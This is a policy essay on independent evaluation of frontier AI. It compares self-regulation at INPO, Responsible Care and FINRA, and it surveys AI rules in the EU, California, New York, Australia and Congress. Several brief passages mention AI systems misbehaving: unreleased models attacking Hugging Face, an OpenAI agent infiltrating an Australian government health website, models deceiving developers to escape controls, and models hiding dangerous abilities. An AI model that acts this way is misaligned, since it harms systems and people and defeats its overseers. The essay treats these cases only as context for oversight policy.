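Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVO laws, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Brundage and colleagues had earlier estimated that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes have a few hundred full-time staff, which is consistent with his figure. Neither figure shows how many of these organisations or staff could evaluate a frontier model at short notice.

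As a rough estimate of demand, suppose each developer releases four models a year and each model needs three specialist reviews, on biology, hacking and loss of control. If each review takes one team the 20 business days that AEF-1 suggests, a developer needs 240 team-days a year, or about one full-time team. With ten people per team, eleven developers would need around 110 people, which today's workforce might just be able to supply. Fifty developers would need nearly 500.

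In practice the shortage would appear sooner, because releases don't arrive at regular intervals. If five developers wanted to launch in the same month, they would need 15 teams that month instead of five. Embedded evaluation would add to the demand, since each developer would need people on site throughout the year. Investigating incidents also takes time. California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites about 80 incidents besides the Hugging Face attack. If each needed as much effort as METR's investigation, the free model access alone would be worth $32 million and researchers could spend up to 1,440 working days on site in total, though most incidents would surely need far less.

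Hardly any prices for evaluations are public. METR doesn't charge developers, and the value of its model access is a poor guide to what its staff's time would cost on the open market. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity in embedded evaluation. Together that is at least $400 million a year, more than 130 times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in 2025. The money will presumably also fund recruitment and work with other developers, so it isn't a price for evaluating Anthropic. Still, the size of the investment suggests that thorough evaluation could cost far more than the industry has spent on shared safety work so far, and small developers would struggle to afford that.

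More money would also take years to produce more experts, and people who already have the skills tend to move between developers, evaluators and government. *Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is a small example. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another works for California's emergency services office, and Ball, who advised on it, is now at OpenAI. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, so their careers will probably have crossed with those of the people they assess. Strict independence rules make sense, but they reduce the number of eligible evaluators. California's registered auditors, for instance, may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the same company within the past 12 months.

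States may turn to ordinary auditing firms to fill the gap. AB 1405 already exempts licensed accountants in good standing from some of its requirements if they meet certain conditions, because they have their own regulator. Accountants are well suited to checking whether a company followed its procedures, and they can take on many clients. But they can't easily judge whether a model has learned to hide a dangerous ability, so the number of audits might grow without much increase in testing.

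### Whether competition lowers standards

Competition could weaken evaluation even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each evaluator independently has a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly passing a dangerous model, and a developer can keep trying until one passes it. With three evaluators to choose from, the chance that the model gets through rises to 27 per cent, and with five, the most that Connecticut can approve, it reaches 41 per cent. If two evaluators both had to approve the model, the chance would fall to 1 per cent.

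These figures assume that evaluators make their mistakes independently. But evaluators who use the same tests will often miss the same danger, so shopping around would help a developer less than the figures indicate, and a second opinion would protect the public less. Even so, the number of evaluators matters less than whether a developer can discard a verdict it doesn't like.

Lawmakers could prevent that by requiring developers to disclose every audit they commission, including those they abandon. SB 813 contains no such rule. IVOs must send the state an annual report on their methods and funding, but it need not include their findings about each developer. Siegel-Singh suggests evaluators share their results so others can judge the quality of their work. Publishing results would make it easier to compare evaluators by how many dangers they find instead of how quickly they approve a model,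 though some results, especially on biological weapons, would have to be shared only with trusted experts.

The researchers who wrote in September also want companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety employees. With a handful of developers, that would be expensive but possible. As more developers reach the frontier, the limited number of evaluators would have to choose between examining a few companies twice and examining all of them once. A second examination of the most capable models is probably worth more than a first examination of less capable ones, because a missed danger would do the most damage there. A state that accepted this would need the authority to decide which developers to examine first, and developers that had to wait would want to know whether they could release their models in the meantime.

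## Three older industries that regulated themselves: nuclear power, chemicals and securities

American nuclear operators, chemical companies and stockbrokers have regulated themselves for decades, so researchers have far more evidence from them than from AI's recent pledges and audits. The nuclear group had 27 members in 2007, the chemical programme has had roughly 150, and the brokers' regulator oversees more than 3,000 firms. The government's role also differs greatly among the three.

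### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody was injured, but the clean-up cost over $1 billion, and some people called for an end to nuclear power. That December the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own plants. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on well over a hundred interviews, depicts safety practices before the accident as appalling and INPO as a powerful force for change.

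The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, still regulates reactor safety. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* explains that the companies oversee INPO but gave it ample authority to press individual members to change. They did so because they recognised that any one utility's actions affect all the others, which is also the idea behind Rees's title.

INPO's members help write its performance objectives and commit to meeting them. Reviewers, including people who do similar work at other plants, then visit each plant, and INPO scores it from 1 (the best) to 4. If 27 companies each reviewed all the others, they would need 702 reviews, whereas INPO can bring in the same kind of expertise with one visit to each plant.

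INPO doesn't publish its scores, and when it passes lessons to other operators it usually leaves out the plant's name. This probably makes staff more willing to admit mistakes. It also means that people who live near a reactor can't find out how INPO rated it.

Chief executives receive the sometimes painful feedback from reviews in person, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. A poor review can also raise a reactor's insurance costs, because the industry's collective insurer considers the score when setting them. INPO can take formal action if a plant performs badly for a long time or doesn't respond. In its first 15 years, it persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay starting them until they had dealt with specific safety problems.

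INPO's board consists entirely of nuclear utility executives. They had a strong reason to be strict with one another, because an accident at another company's plant could turn the public against their own. Without that shared risk, there would normally be reason to expect leniency from such a board.

INPO can also turn to the NRC, and it doesn't have to do so often for utilities to know that it can. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Lenox, 2000) quotes Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and reports that INPO had twice chosen to give the agency its assessment of a plant. The NRC then carried out its own inspections and ordered a shutdown in one case.

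Nuclear plants have become safer, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to INPO. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, reports gains over 20 years in worker safety, public safety and reliability, and credits the utilities, the NRC and INPO together. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit. Researchers also can't compare members with non-members, because every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO.

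Some critics think INPO goes too far. The blogger Jack Devanney argues that the big utilities control it and don't welcome new competitors. He calls it a bloated monopoly whose dues are about as large as a plant's liability insurance premium. In 2019 INPO's chief executive gave Congress 36 pages of testimony and, Devanney says, never mentioned cost. Cost is a weaker objection in an industry that can contaminate a region than in most others. But if the companies that pay for inspections also benefit when newcomers can't afford them, they have less reason to keep the price down.

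### When pressure failed at Peach Bottom

INPO knew the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was in trouble more than two years before the government closed it. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" and called the problems longstanding, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. INPO's president, Zack Pate, also wrote to the chairman of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant. Three Mile Island Alert's *Peach Bottom chronology* quotes him as calling standards "unacceptably low". INPO had identified 431 shortfalls, 141 of which involved staff performance.

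The federal regulator, the NRC, had not done much better with mild measures. It had imposed three civil penalties in 1983 and 1984 for violations caused by staff errors. In June 1986 it reported that it saw no effective effort by managers to improve the plant's operation. A senior NRC official also wrote to Philadelphia Electric's chairman, who thus heard much the same criticism from the industry and the government.

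On 31 March 1987, after a tip, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down indefinitely. Operators had been sleeping on the job, playing video games and having rubber-band fights. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* describes testimony that three of the four people responsible for running the plant had been asleep at the same time at least twice.

The NRC also imposed a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in its history. The shutdown cost Philadelphia Electric far more, about $250 million including plant modifications, replacement power and its share of the fine. The company had already absorbed years of criticism and several penalties, and could easily have absorbed this fine too, but the shutdown was the first measure too expensive to ignore.

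Even then the company was slow to change. INPO returned in October 1987 and found "little clearly demonstrable action" to hold corporate managers accountable. In a later report, INPO called the plant an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and Philadelphia Electric's president resigned on 3 February 1988 (Three Mile Island Alert, 2019). The company retrained all its control-room operators and replaced their high-backed chairs with less comfortable ones before the NRC let the plant restart in 1989.

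INPO's inspectors had been right about Peach Bottom, so better detection would not have made much difference. INPO could not close the plant and had to persuade managers who weren't listening. Its criticism had more effect once the plant was shut, because the company then needed to convince people that it could run a reactor again.

The NRC was an imperfect backstop. In the mid-1980s it had no guidelines for deciding when to shut a plant, and it closed some plants while leaving others with similar problems open. An unpredictable regulator can still frighten companies, but it is less useful to an industry body that wants to warn a member what will happen next.

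### Responsible Care and its missing penalties

The American chemical industry had a similar reason to regulate itself. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In the industry's polls, most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a facility.

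In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to follow ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The practices covered pollution, accident prevention, workers' safety, transport, the use of products and relations with local communities.

The codes required companies to have certain procedures but not to achieve particular results. For example, companies had to keep reducing their waste and emissions, but each decided by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy this requirement either by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

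Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by 2000. It offered help to members that were slow to adopt the codes, which one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains this leniency, since it limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking an agreement.

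Supporters of such programmes argue that companies can improve without penalties because executives don't want to look bad in front of their peers, managers may come to see higher standards as normal, and companies can copy methods that save money as well as reducing pollution. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes two ways that members can free ride. Badly run companies may join to improve their image, and companies may do less than they promised after joining. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective action problems in the programme and argued that there were more effective ways to regulate the industry.

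### Did members clean up faster?

King and Lenox tested the two views with data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 were members of Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 were members in 1996. The members were mostly large and owned about a third of the facilities.

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions. Because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, they weighted each one by the inverse of its "reportable quantity", the size of spill that triggers emergency action under federal law. That quantity is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

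They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year. A plant that emitted more than predicted had positive relative emissions. A company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by their share of its production, and a fall in the score from one year to the next counted as an improvement. Their main regression was:

Improvement = β′x + δ(RC) + ε

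RC is 1 for members of Responsible Care and 0 for other companies. The vector x contains characteristics that might also affect improvement, such as the company's size, its existing emissions and how well known it was. The researchers measured the last of these by asking business students whether they recognised the company's name or brands. The term ε is the variation the model doesn't explain. If members improved faster than similar non-members, δ would be positive.

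The estimated effect of membership in Responsible Care was negative and statistically significant, which means that members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox added a separate term for each company or facility, to account for lasting unobserved differences, the effect was still negative but no longer significant. In that version, the estimate depended only on the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that Responsible Care made members worse, but more confident that it hadn't helped them improve faster than non-members.

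Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to be members. This fits the suspicion that some joined for protection, but members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were in 1990. King and Lenox also acknowledge that their models explained only a small part of the variation in improvement.

The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members progressed faster after 1990, possibly because the programme drew attention to them, while members continued at about their earlier pace. Lenox credited most of the industry's improvement to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

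A later study was less favourable to the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, examined 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. After accounting for companies' choice of whether to join, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of reductions.

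By contrast, when the same two researchers studied accidents, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 per cent (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*). Another method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, though even the smaller reduction would save about $180 million a year.

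These findings are compatible. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and injure its workers, so managers have a strong reason to use a rival's advice on preventing one. Routine emissions mostly harm people outside the company. Advice and peer pressure may be enough when a company suffers much of the harm from its own mistakes, but not when outsiders do.

### What outside certification changed

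The association responded to criticism by replacing its codes with a management system and adding outside checks, which became mandatory in 2005. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says his research with Lenox contributed directly to the reform. He thinks effective programmes need impartial evaluation, a threat from regulators or campaigners, and a forum where members can revise the rules.

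Studies so far have found no clear benefit from the reform. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after the new requirement, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no such effect on the number or severity of accidents. The studies can't rule out a small benefit, but a large one would probably have shown up.

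The design of the audits suggests some reasons. *Responsible Care*, a page by the auditing company SRI Quality System Registrar, explains that auditors check each company against the management system specification. They certify its headquarters but only a fraction of its plants. The chemical association also set up the board that oversees the approval of auditors. A company with well-organised procedures could thus pass its audit and go on polluting as much as before.

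This is an uncomfortable precedent for the White House Accord, which also has auditors check each company's own controls. The auditors would need to examine results as well, such as whether a model can still help someone build a weapon once the company's safeguards are in place.

Responsible Care continues on a similar scale, with more than 150 companies participating in 2023, according to 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program*. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) says that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. But the council doesn't compare those cuts with non-members' results, a comparison that King and Lenox's work shows is necessary.

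### How FINRA regulates thousands of brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that regulates American brokerage firms, which must register with it to do securities business with the public. A firm that FINRA expels must therefore stop doing that business, whereas a chemical company that left its trade association could keep making chemicals.

FINRA's *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026) describes a board of industry and public governors and a budget that comes mainly from fees. The arrangement counts as supervised self-regulation because federal law makes FINRA responsible for supervising its members, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. FINRA generally needs the SEC's approval to change its rules, and firms can appeal FINRA's penalties to the SEC.

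FINRA's 3,184 member firms, 2,832 of them small, employed 639,723 registered representatives in 2025 (FINRA, 2026). Besides examining firms, FINRA can use a great deal of routine data. Its *Key Statistics* show that in 2024 it processed an average of 716 billion market events a day, reviewed more than 75,000 advertisements and other sales messages, and received nearly 12,000 complaints directly from investors.

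It also punishes people regularly. The totals for 2020 to 2024, which include some cases that FINRA handled on behalf of stock exchanges, are:

| Penalty | Total, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|
| Firms expelled | 19 |
| Firms suspended | 16 |
| Individuals barred | 1,102 |
| Individuals suspended | 1,700 |

FINRA rarely expels firms; it expelled four in 2024, about one in 800. It is much more willing to punish individuals, who can lose their careers even if their employer survives. Proposals for AI contain little about this kind of penalty. A manager who hides a bad test result might worry more about losing the right to work in the industry than about a fine for a trillion-dollar company.

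### Where FINRA falls short

FINRA's best-known failure is Bernard Madoff's fraud. FINRA and its predecessor supervised his brokerage, but the fraud came to light in December 2008 because he confessed. FINRA said the fraud was in his investment-advisory business, which was outside its jurisdiction. That partly excuses FINRA. The SEC, which did have jurisdiction, also missed the fraud. Two layers of supervision provide less protection than they seem to if each supervisor relies on the other or both believe the same lies.

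FINRA's disciplinary actions fell from 808 in 2020 to 730 in 2024, and the decline continued in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). Fines in 2025 would have fallen by 15 per cent without a single $26 million penalty against Robinhood. The lawyer Brian Rubin attributes part of the decline in cases to a rising stock market, fewer firms, and FINRA's preference for resolving some problems without formal action. That preference could mean either sensible persuasion or excessive leniency, and one can't tell which from the number of cases.

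Small firms have long felt that FINRA treats them more harshly than large ones, according to Lisa Colone, a former chief counsel in its enforcement department. In InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire as actions against firms fall*, she said that recent statistics strengthen this perception, though there may be legitimate reasons for the figures. A small broker may well break rules more often because it has fewer compliance staff. But small firms also have less money for lawyers, which makes them easier targets for a regulator that wants to win its cases.

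FINRA is a private company with the power to put others out of business, which raises a further question of accountability. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred it from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI standards body with the power to block a release would probably face similar lawsuits. Congress would have to give a public agency a real opportunity to review the body's decisions, which would slow the process.

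### Size matters less than the power to exclude

The three industries differ in several ways at once, so nobody can isolate the effect of size by comparing them.

| | INPO | Responsible Care | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 27 (2007) | 160 studied (1996), over 150 (2023) | 3,184 (2025) |
| Shared reputation | Very strong | Strong, especially after Bhopal | Weaker, since customers can blame one broker |
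| Detection | Visits by INPO staff and other operators | Self-assessment, with outside certification from 2005 | Examinations, trading data and complaints |
| Sanctions | Peer pressure, higher insurance costs, referral to the NRC | Possible expulsion, which it had never used by 2000 | Fines, suspension, expulsion and bans on individuals |
| Does the law require membership? | No, though every operator belongs | No | Yes, to deal with the public |
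| Backstop | The NRC can close a plant | Environmental agencies enforce the law but not the codes | The SEC supervises FINRA |

FINRA is the largest of the three, with about 20 times as many members as Responsible Care, yet it detects and punishes far more misconduct. So a large group can regulate itself.

Legal compulsion explains much of the difference. Olson's theory allows for this, because he thought large groups needed coercion or separate incentives. A chemical company could leave its association if it disliked an expensive code, but a broker that disliked a FINRA rule could leave only by giving up its customers.

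When membership is compulsory, the fine needed to deter cheating also rises little as the number of members grows. Under the assumptions of the earlier illustration, it rises from 3.3 times the cost of proper evaluation with twelve members to just under four times with 3,184, although the regulator has to hire enough examiners to maintain its rate of detection. The regulator can fund the examiners through fees, because firms must pay the fees to stay in business.

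The nuclear case better fits the theory that small groups cooperate more easily. INPO's members could all know one another, and no law made them join. But INPO had the NRC's backing and, as King and Lenox point out, a less competitive market. They suspect it succeeded partly because "informed outsiders" could punish companies that cheated. Without such outsiders, a small group might have had the same trouble with every member that INPO had with Peach Bottom.

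### Where AI is different

AI developers share some of the conditions that made INPO possible. There are few of them, most of the expertise is inside the industry, and a serious accident at one could bring restrictions on all. Like nuclear operators, they also can't rely on disasters to reveal poor safety practices, because a company may be careless for years before causing one.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the White House commission on the disaster considered recommending a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chair, Bill Reilly, said that any new organisation would be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). In *Fateful Bankers*, Zaring (2011) objected to a proposal to apply the nuclear and chemical models to finance. He worried that it would keep out new competitors. He also thought that the danger banks share is insolvency, whereas nuclear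 and chemical companies fear that the public will condemn them all for one company's mistake.

The first obstacle to copying INPO in AI is how fast the technology changes. Nuclear operators ran much the same reactors for decades, so a procedure that worked well at one plant was likely to be useful at others for years. An AI inspectorate would have to revise its standards constantly, and a good score would soon be out of date, as happened with the results of OpenAI and Anthropic's joint exercise.

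Results are also harder to measure for AI. King and Lenox could check the chemical industry's claims only because federal law made factories report their emissions, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Brokers leave records of their trades. There is no comparable measure of how dangerous an AI model is, and even detailed logs can be misleading, as METR found at OpenAI. The number of reported incidents is a poor substitute, since an honest company with good monitoring would report more than a careless one.

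Competition is a more serious difficulty. When INPO began, American utilities mostly sold electricity in their own territories at prices that regulators controlled, so an engineer from one could inspect another's plant without either company losing customers. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers and fear that rivals will copy their models. They couldn't easily lend staff to inspect one another, so an AI version of INPO would have to do without one of its best sources of expertise or accept strict limits on what visiting inspectors could see.

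Foreign rivals also weaken the sanctions. FINRA can keep a broker away from American investors, and the NRC can close an American reactor, but neither kind of power would work against a Chinese open-weight model that Americans can download. A strict rule that covered only American developers might also push some customers towards less careful companies abroad.

Nuclear power offers some encouragement about cooperation between countries. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators to share lessons, and both Soviet and Western operators joined. They could agree partly because an accident in one country damaged the industry's reputation in all the others. American and Chinese AI developers might exchange warnings about accidents for the same reason, but letting one another inspect unreleased models would be much harder.

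FINRA is also a misleading model because it mostly deals with everyday misconduct. Such misconduct happens often enough for examiners to learn what to look for, and FINRA can order firms to compensate the victims. In 2024 it ordered $24 million in restitution. The worst AI accidents could do more harm than any company could compensate, and regulators might not get enough practice to recognise the warning signs. FINRA's methods would probably work better for frequent problems, such as false claims about testing or failures to report incidents, than for preventing a catastrophe.

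### Could insurance create an INPO for AI?

Trout thinks compulsory insurance could supply some of the financial pressure that nuclear operators put on one another. Insurance can encourage carelessness, because the insured company no longer pays the full cost of an accident. An insurer can offset this by charging risky customers more, making customers pay part of any loss, inspecting them, and refusing to cover those that don't take precautions. It can also pay for safety research that all its customers can use. Insurance makes an industry safer only if these efforts outweigh the carelessness it encourages.

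Trout doubts that an ordinary insurance market would do this for AI. Besides underpricing policies, insurers sometimes settle for paperwork that does little to reduce risk, and they tend to exclude catastrophes. He proposes a narrow law that would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, leaving everyday risks to other policies. The law would bar each developer from setting up a captive insurer, a subsidiary that insures its parent. Ideally, the developers would form a single specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its customers.

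A mutual insurer would give its members a direct interest in one another's safety. Suppose five developers own it equally and one causes an accident that costs the insurer $10 billion. If the members have to cover that loss equally, each loses $2 billion, including the four that did nothing wrong. They would want inspectors to find problems at a rival before an accident, and a careless member to pay higher premiums. With 50 equal members, each would lose only $200 million and have less reason to check the inspectors' work.

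Mutual insurance would improve on a shared reputation because members would have to cover a definite sum of money whether or not the public blamed them. It would also make the link between ratings and premiums much stronger than INPO's, since the insurer would either carry out the inspections or rely on them to set its prices. But the inspectors would need access to unreleased models, and the mutual would have to keep their findings secret from the competing developers that owned it.

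Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could benefit if the law required developers to buy insurance, though he says the company didn't fund this research. His argument doesn't require trusting an insurer, because he concedes that insurance often fails to reduce harm and that a badly designed requirement would be worse than a narrow one. The hardest practical problem is still pricing, because with so little history, a mutual might charge a dangerous developer far too little.

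A single mutual would also have great power over newcomers. If the law required cover and only one organisation sold it, its owners could keep a competitor out by refusing to insure it or by charging a premium it couldn't afford. There might be good safety reasons for either, so abuse would be hard to prove. Congress could require the mutual to offer cover to any developer that met published conditions, and let a public official hear appeals over refusals and prices. That official would need to understand the risks well enough to overrule the mutual.

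## Public regulators: the European Union, California, Australia and the bills in Congress

American nuclear operators behaved better partly because a federal agency could close their plants. By December 2026, the European Union had comparable power over frontier AI models on its market. California could fine large developers, and New York would gain that power in January 2027. Australia had announced a regulator and Congress was considering several bills, but neither had passed a law.

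### European rules that developers helped to shape

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that the EU had to modify its AI Act hurriedly in 2023, after ChatGPT drew attention to generative AI. The resulting duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. They are strictest for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to break its safeguards, and must reduce any serious risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

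These are broad principles, much like those Schuett and colleagues recommend for a new regulator. The detail is in a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with comments from nearly a thousand participants, and developers had their own workshops. The European Commission then approved the text. Developers could therefore influence the rules, but they didn't have the final say and don't enforce them. They have less control than brokers have over FINRA, whose board includes industry governors.

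The Code's safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Each signatory sets out in advance what level of risk it will accept, tests the model, and sends a report to the Commission's AI Office.

A signatory must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or the signatory has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception is a weakness while the field consists of a few dozen organisations, because a developer that starts looking during a busy month might search in good faith and find nobody free.

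The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the Code included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The safety chapter's first signatories therefore included four of the five largest American developers and none of the six Chinese companies counted earlier.

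Although Meta refused to sign the Code, it has the same duties under the Act as the signatories. It has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate, whereas a signatory can use the Code to show that it complies. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

### What the Commission can do to a developer

The Commission has had its full enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to fix, restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing access is enough to incur a fine.

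A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million. If it had a one-in-four chance of being caught, its expected fine would be €150 million. At the same odds, the expected fine for a first violation of New York's law would be $250,000.

The Act has gaps. Models that were on the market before August 2025 don't have to comply until August 2027. The Act largely excludes models that a company uses only internally, so it might not have covered the unreleased models that attacked Hugging Face. An order to withdraw a model has little effect once its weights are public.

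By early December the Commission had held these powers for only four months, which is little time to investigate a developer, hear its defence and impose a fine that would survive an appeal. Developers will judge the threat of a fine largely by how the Commission handles its first difficult case, not just by the maximum it could impose.

### What California and New York already require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, according to Tam, in *United States*. Both laws place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, mostly requiring them to disclose their safety practices.

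Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though it doesn't have to involve any. The developer must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

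Singer and colleagues explain the reasoning behind SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for certainty may leave the public exposed to serious harm. California therefore let companies design their own precautions, but required them to disclose the evidence and gave public bodies a way to check it. Officials should then know more when they write the next law.

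How much regulators learn depends on what companies have to report. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a federal draft from June 2026 and finds that the state definitions of a critical incident require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, in cases where the draft didn't. The state definitions do include models that deceive their developers to escape controls, which the draft left out. If an agent broke out of a test without deceiving its developers or doing any damage, the escape might therefore not count as a critical incident in either state, although regulators could learn a lot from it.

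The state penalties are also small, ranging from $1 million to $3 million, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The June draft would have allowed up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued, so a developer that broke one rule for 30 days could have owed $30 million.

Neither state can block a release under these laws. Their strongest effect may be indirect, because the framework a company has published and must follow gives prosecutors a definite standard for judging its conduct. Having to follow it also gives the company a reason to promise only what it is sure it can do.

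### What California and Australia propose

California's expert panel wants the state to go well beyond disclosure. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the panel's report of 18 November 2026 calls for independent monitors inside the labs. It also calls for the state to have the power to order emergency shutdowns if a catastrophe is imminent and to "cap" recursive self-improvement, in which an AI trains a more powerful successor without human help.

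A cap would be hard to enforce because officials would need an agreed measure of how much of a company's research its AI was doing, and the company would hold nearly all the records. Hashim and colleagues mention limiting the share of computing power that a company spends on research and development. Monitors could check that more easily than how independently an AI had worked, but a company that made its research more efficient could speed up without exceeding the limit.

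None of the recommendations is law yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work with the legislature from January to carry them out. California is better placed to try than most states because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there.

Australia is at an earlier stage. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate for mandatory protections, on the same day as it published the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government health website that included a Medicare statistics portal. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties for any frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia:

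- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from its models;
- allow independent evaluation;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- publish a safety and security framework;
- respond to new standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. That division seems sensible, because testing a model and winning a court case take different skills. But Piper Alderman points out that the government hadn't defined a frontier company, said what an independent evaluation would involve, or given a start date. The government also hadn't settled how large the penalties would be or whether directors would be personally liable.

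The plan also doesn't settle whether companies can report an incident without giving the regulator evidence against them. A parliamentary committee had recommended expanding "limited use" protections, which restrict how the government can use information that a company volunteers. The announcement didn't mention them, although the government accepted the review's separate recommendation to explore something similar. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar worry about its own warning system. Protecting companies that report promptly makes sense, as long as the government can still use evidence from other sources to punish them.

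### Three bills in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a long draft called the Great American AI Act. They introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls that pace fast for Congress on any subject.

The July text defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, large developers would have had to report such risks even from models they used only internally. The federal government would have licensed private verifiers. Fines would have been up to $1 million per violation per day.

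That version would also have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents this as a way to prevent a "patchwork" of state rules in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Trahan's revised version, which she outlined on 19 November, would replace weaker state laws but keep more protective ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It also adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. Obernolte has not formally joined the new bill.

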